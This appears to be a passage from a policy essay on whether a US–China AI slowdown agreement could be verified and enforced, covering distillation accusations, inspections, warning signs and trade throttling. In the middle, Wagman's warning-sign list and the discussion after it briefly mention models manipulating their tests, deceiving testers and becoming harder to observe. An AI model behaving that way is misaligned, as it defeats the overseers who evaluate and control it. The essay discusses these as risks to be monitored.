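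Attendance was the only compliance anyone could measure, and the two sides met once in eight months. China had not promised to hold a second round by a particular date or to limit its weapons. The Pentagon's estimate of China's stockpile rose from more than 500 warheads in 2023 to more than 600 in 2024, but this growth broke no agreement. The case is therefore weak evidence that China cheats, though it does suggest that Beijing treats talks as a favor it can withdraw when it is angry about something else.

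That habit would be a serious problem for an AI agreement whose checks depended on regular meetings, because an arms sale to Taiwan could stop the meetings. Inspectors who live near a data center, or sensors that transmit continuously, would be less vulnerable to such interruptions. China could still expel the inspectors or disconnect the sensors, but the United States would notice within hours. The agreement could allow either side to resume development as soon as that happened.

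The suspension also did not end all cooperation on nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi issued their statement on human control four months later, while the arms control talks were still suspended.

### The accusation of 8 September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of distilling American AI models on an "industrial scale". Distillation means training one model on another's answers so that it learns to imitate the other. The agencies' report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says the companies have extracted billions of tokens (small pieces of text) since at least late 2024. It calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and says the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it.

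The White House had made a similar accusation in April. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, also warned at the time that distillation can remove a model's guardrails, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

China replied the next day. Its foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited Chinese progress to self-reliance, as ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported. The commerce ministry called distillation common and neutral, said American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry also said China was still willing to hold the planned AI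 dialogue.

The comparison with American companies is only partly fair. Many Chinese developers release their models for anyone to download, often under licenses that permit this kind of use. The American agencies say the Chinese companies got around regional restrictions and broke American developers' terms for customers, but they agree that distillation itself is a legitimate technique.

The distillation accusation is more relevant to whether Beijing would restrain its own companies than to whether it would break an agreement itself. The alleged violation was of a company's terms of use rather than an agreement between governments, and knowing about distillation is different from directing or supporting it. A pause would require Beijing to stop its companies from doing something profitable, and the agencies believe it probably knew about the distillation and let it continue. However, Beijing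 had no agreement with Washington that required it to intervene, so its inaction does not show what it would do after signing one.

Even with good evidence of a violation, it would still be hard to establish whether a government was behind it. American developers keep records of how customers use their models, so they should know far more about distillation than about a secret data center in China. Yet the agencies described the Chinese government's role in distillation only as likely. An agreement could avoid this problem by making each government responsible for its companies, whether or not officials knew what those companies were doing.

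Treasury Secretary Bessent drew a different conclusion on the day the agencies published their accusation: "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." The same day, he said the United States could not pause because the Chinese would not. That argument is weaker if Chinese companies depend on American models as heavily as he and the agencies believe, because an American pause would leave them with nothing newer to copy. They could still catch up with the existing American models and then continue more slowly on their own.

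### Spies at unofficial talks

American and Chinese academics and retired officials have met several times to discuss AI since the government talks in Geneva. China wants more of these meetings, and participants say the meetings prepare the way for official talks. According to ChinaTechNews, US officials are skeptical of the meetings and allege that China sends spies to them. The article does not name the officials or give an example, so the allegation is hard to assess.

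It would not be surprising if this were true, since intelligence agencies take an interest in any meeting where foreign experts talk freely about advanced technology. But having a spy at a conference does not violate an agreement, and the organizers can limit the damage by choosing what to discuss.

Inspectors are a bigger worry because they would see much more than a conference guest does. China also has reason to worry, because American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Each government would have to assume that some of the other's inspectors worked for intelligence services. They could limit what inspectors learned by, for example, letting them carry only jointly approved equipment or using sensors that report only whether training is taking place.

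### Would the United States accept inspectors?

American officials have said much more about whether China would accept checks than whether the United States would. No member of the Trump administration appears to have said publicly whether Chinese or international inspectors could enter an American AI laboratory, and members of Congress who support verification have not been much clearer.

| What China might ask to check | What it would need to see | What US officials have said |
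|---|---|---|
| AI laboratories | Training records, test results and staff | Bessent expects to exchange testing methods but has not offered access |
| Data centers | Chips, cables and power use | The senators who asked for "technological verification" did not explain how China would check American sites, at least in the published extracts |
| Military systems | Records of human decisions | Bessent says humans will be involved but has not offered records |
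| Government tests of models | Methods, thresholds and results | The administration has not released the details |

Kratsios came closest to an answer when he rejected control of AI by international bodies. Without an international inspectorate, the checks would have to be bilateral, so Chinese government employees would visit American companies. Congress might find that harder to accept than visits by a neutral agency. Sandia National Laboratories noted that China and the United States also disagree about the proper role of bodies such as the United Nations, so even choosing the inspectors could be difficult.

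The United States has accepted intrusive inspections before. Under the INF Treaty, Soviet inspectors kept watch outside a factory in Magna, Utah, owned by Hercules, a private company. But they were looking for missiles large enough to measure as they left the gate. An AI laboratory produces a file, and the laboratory's most valuable secrets may be ideas that an engineer could explain in a few minutes.

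The US record on chemical weapons inspections is less encouraging. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids members to refuse short-notice inspections, but the 1998 law that Congress passed to carry it out allowed the president to refuse any that might threaten national security. The law also barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories outside the country. If Congress added similar exceptions to an AI agreement, China would ask for them too, and each government could then keep inspectors out of the buildings the other most wanted to see.

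Military systems would be even harder to verify. The United States would probably not show China the software that controls its weapons. The Pentagon's internal approvals for autonomous weapons may reassure Congress, but China has no way to check them.

The administration has also been secretive about how it tests American models before release, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). It has some good reasons for secrecy about the tests themselves. A test of whether a model can attack power stations could teach attackers what to try, and developers who saw the questions could train their models to pass. Those reasons apply less to other details, such as who decides that a model has failed and what happens to it then.

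This secrecy limits what Bessent can offer. China could not tell whether an American model had passed a test if it did not know that the test existed, what counted as passing or whether the company had agreed to take part. Washington would also be in a weak position to demand such details from Beijing. Washington could start by publishing the general procedure and the number of models tested, while keeping the test questions secret. Chinese officials could then compare that information with what American companies do, though this would not amount to verification.

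Chinese officials also have reasons to doubt American restraint in cyberspace. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, a reporter asked Trump whether he had raised hacking with Xi. Trump said that he had, that Xi had talked about American attacks on China, and that "what they do, we do too". CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* called this a significant concession because it seemed to equate the two countries' hacking.

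The remark also points to a problem with monitoring. Some US–Soviet treaties prohibited each side from interfering with the other's national technical means of verification, which in practice protected spy satellites. The best equivalent for AI might be hacking into the other country's laboratories and data centers. Neither government could agree to leave its networks open to hacking, so each would try to block some of the monitoring the agreement relied on.

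### Beijing's doubts about American motives

China's suspicion limits what Washington could obtain even with a sincere offer. According to ChinaTechNews, Beijing has long avoided bilateral negotiations on subjects where it thinks it is behind, and it worries that talk of AI safety is a pretext for preserving the American lead. China has about one-seventh of America's computing power, according to the same article, and an equal freeze would preserve that gap.

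In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official who told Congress that a verified deal might be possible, recalled telling a Chinese counterpart in Beijing how long it took the Americans and Soviets to coordinate on nuclear weapons after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." The reply supports McGuire's claim that Chinese strategists associate arms control with Soviet decline, though a single remark doesn't establish government policy.

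Inspections would also show how far behind China was. A country that is behind may want to hide its weakness from its rival, as the Soviet Union did around 1960, when it had far fewer long-range missiles than many Americans feared. China might therefore refuse to declare its chips even if it had no plan to cheat.

China has shown some signs of flexibility. It has often wanted looser chip controls as a condition for discussing AI, but the ChinaTechNews article reports that an adviser to its government said it might no longer insist on this, because Chinese laboratories have released impressive models since April. A September column in Jewish World Review argued that Chinese leaders already take the dangers seriously and mainly need convincing that safety is not "another name for holding China back". The distillation dispute and tighter chip rules make it harder to convince them.

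### Shared warning signs with enforceable brakes

Two proposals from the autumn of 2026 try to design an agreement for governments that distrust each other. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. Wagman is a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School and used to head Israel's authority against money laundering. She wants cheating to be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that both governments would rather comply.

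She would not negotiate a permanent speed limit for AI. Washington and Beijing would instead agree in advance on warning signs that a dangerous ability was approaching. Her examples include:

- AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research
- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests
- sharp progress toward dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual increases in the use of compute
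- changes that make it harder for people to see what a model is doing

If the signs showed that an ability was arriving faster than the safeguards against it, developers would have to slow or stop certain work before reaching that ability. The governments could disagree about censorship, surveillance or military power as long as they agreed that neither gains from AI that escapes control or helps someone cause a catastrophe.

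This plan is more attractive than an immediate pause to an official who thinks the danger is exaggerated. If Trump is right that the warnings are a hoax, the warning signs might never appear, and the United States would lose little. The plan also gives China a reason to sign while it is behind, because it might halt the leading American developers first.

Wagman's experience suggests how enforcement might work. She chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body whose members assess one another's controls on money laundering. The FATF publishes lists of countries with serious failings, which makes banks more cautious about doing business there. In an article in May, Wagman (2026) called for governments to use the experience of people who coordinate between "parties that do not trust each other".

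FATF's methods work best on countries that need foreign banks more than foreign banks need them. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest possible rating for revealing who really owns companies, but FATF did not add the country to its lists. A similar body for AI might find it just as hard to punish the United States or China, the two countries that matter most.

Brookings objects that red lines should come after years of exchanging information have restored at least a little trust. But Wagman's plan is meant for governments that lack this trust, and if AI develops as quickly as its leading developers expect, those governments may not have years to build trust.

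A more damaging objection is that the developer sees most of the warning signs first. A satellite might detect an unusual increase in compute, but not that AI now does 80% of a laboratory's research or that a model has started to deceive its testers. The plan therefore depends on a company reporting a discovery that would force it to slow down, perhaps when it is about to gain a large lead. The company's government would have the same reason to keep quiet.

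This makes the 50% detection threshold from the two-player game harder to reach. Under Wagman's plan, the other country must learn both that a developer has reached a warning sign and that it has failed to slow down. If the chances of learning each are equal and independent, each must be above about 71% for the combined chance to exceed 50%. Outside experts working inside the laboratories, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed, could improve the odds. But Wagman notes that such evaluators solve the problem only within a company unless the rival government has a reason to believe them.

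### The threat of throttling

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, focus on getting China to agree in the first place. They argue that China won't accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to give China a reason to accept a mutual deal. Their subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", could mean a threat to restrict trade or an exchange in which Washington gives up throttling China's AI industry in return for a slowdown on both sides. In either case, chips and chip-making tools are the obvious things to restrict.

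Suppose that an open race is worth 2 to China, as in the earlier game, but that a pause which keeps it in second place is worth only 1.5. China then prefers to race. Suppose also that throttling would reduce the value of racing to 1. If China believes the United States will carry out the threat with probability *t*, racing is worth:

2(1 − *t*) + *t* = 2 − *t*

China should accept the pause if *t* is greater than one half. With these illustrative numbers, the threat can work without being carried out, provided China believes it. Washington could also make the pause more attractive by loosening chip controls. If that raised the pause's value to China from 1.5 to 2.1, China would accept without any new threat.

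The idea fits some of the evidence. Chinese hacking fell after the United States indicted officers and prepared sanctions, although FireEye thought several other causes contributed. Pressure could also help keep China in an agreement after it signed, if Washington promised to restore the restrictions whenever it detected a serious violation.

However, China has good reason to doubt the threat, which is the proposal's greatest weakness. CSIS reports that in December 2025 the administration paused plans for sanctions over Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion that may have exposed nearly every American's phone data, because officials feared damaging a trade deal. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that the same fear kept Washington from imposing new export controls in response to Chinese spying. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness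 to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that this fear was giving China leverage, even though China did not want the chips Washington had offered to sell.

China can throttle the United States in return. It dominates the refining of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets in cars, aircraft and weapons, and it restricted exports of several of them in 2025. If Beijing concludes from the past year that the chance of American throttling is only 30%, racing is still worth 1.7 to it, and it should refuse the pause. The Commerce Department may have raised that estimate by issuing tighter chip rules in November 2026, in the same week that Trump met Xi.

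The threat only works if China also believes that the United States would hold back if China complied. Washington has repeatedly tightened chip controls since 2022, even though there was no AI agreement for China to violate, and some members of Congress want to write the controls into law. If Chinese leaders expect the controls to continue whatever they sign, they have little reason to give up anything to avoid them.
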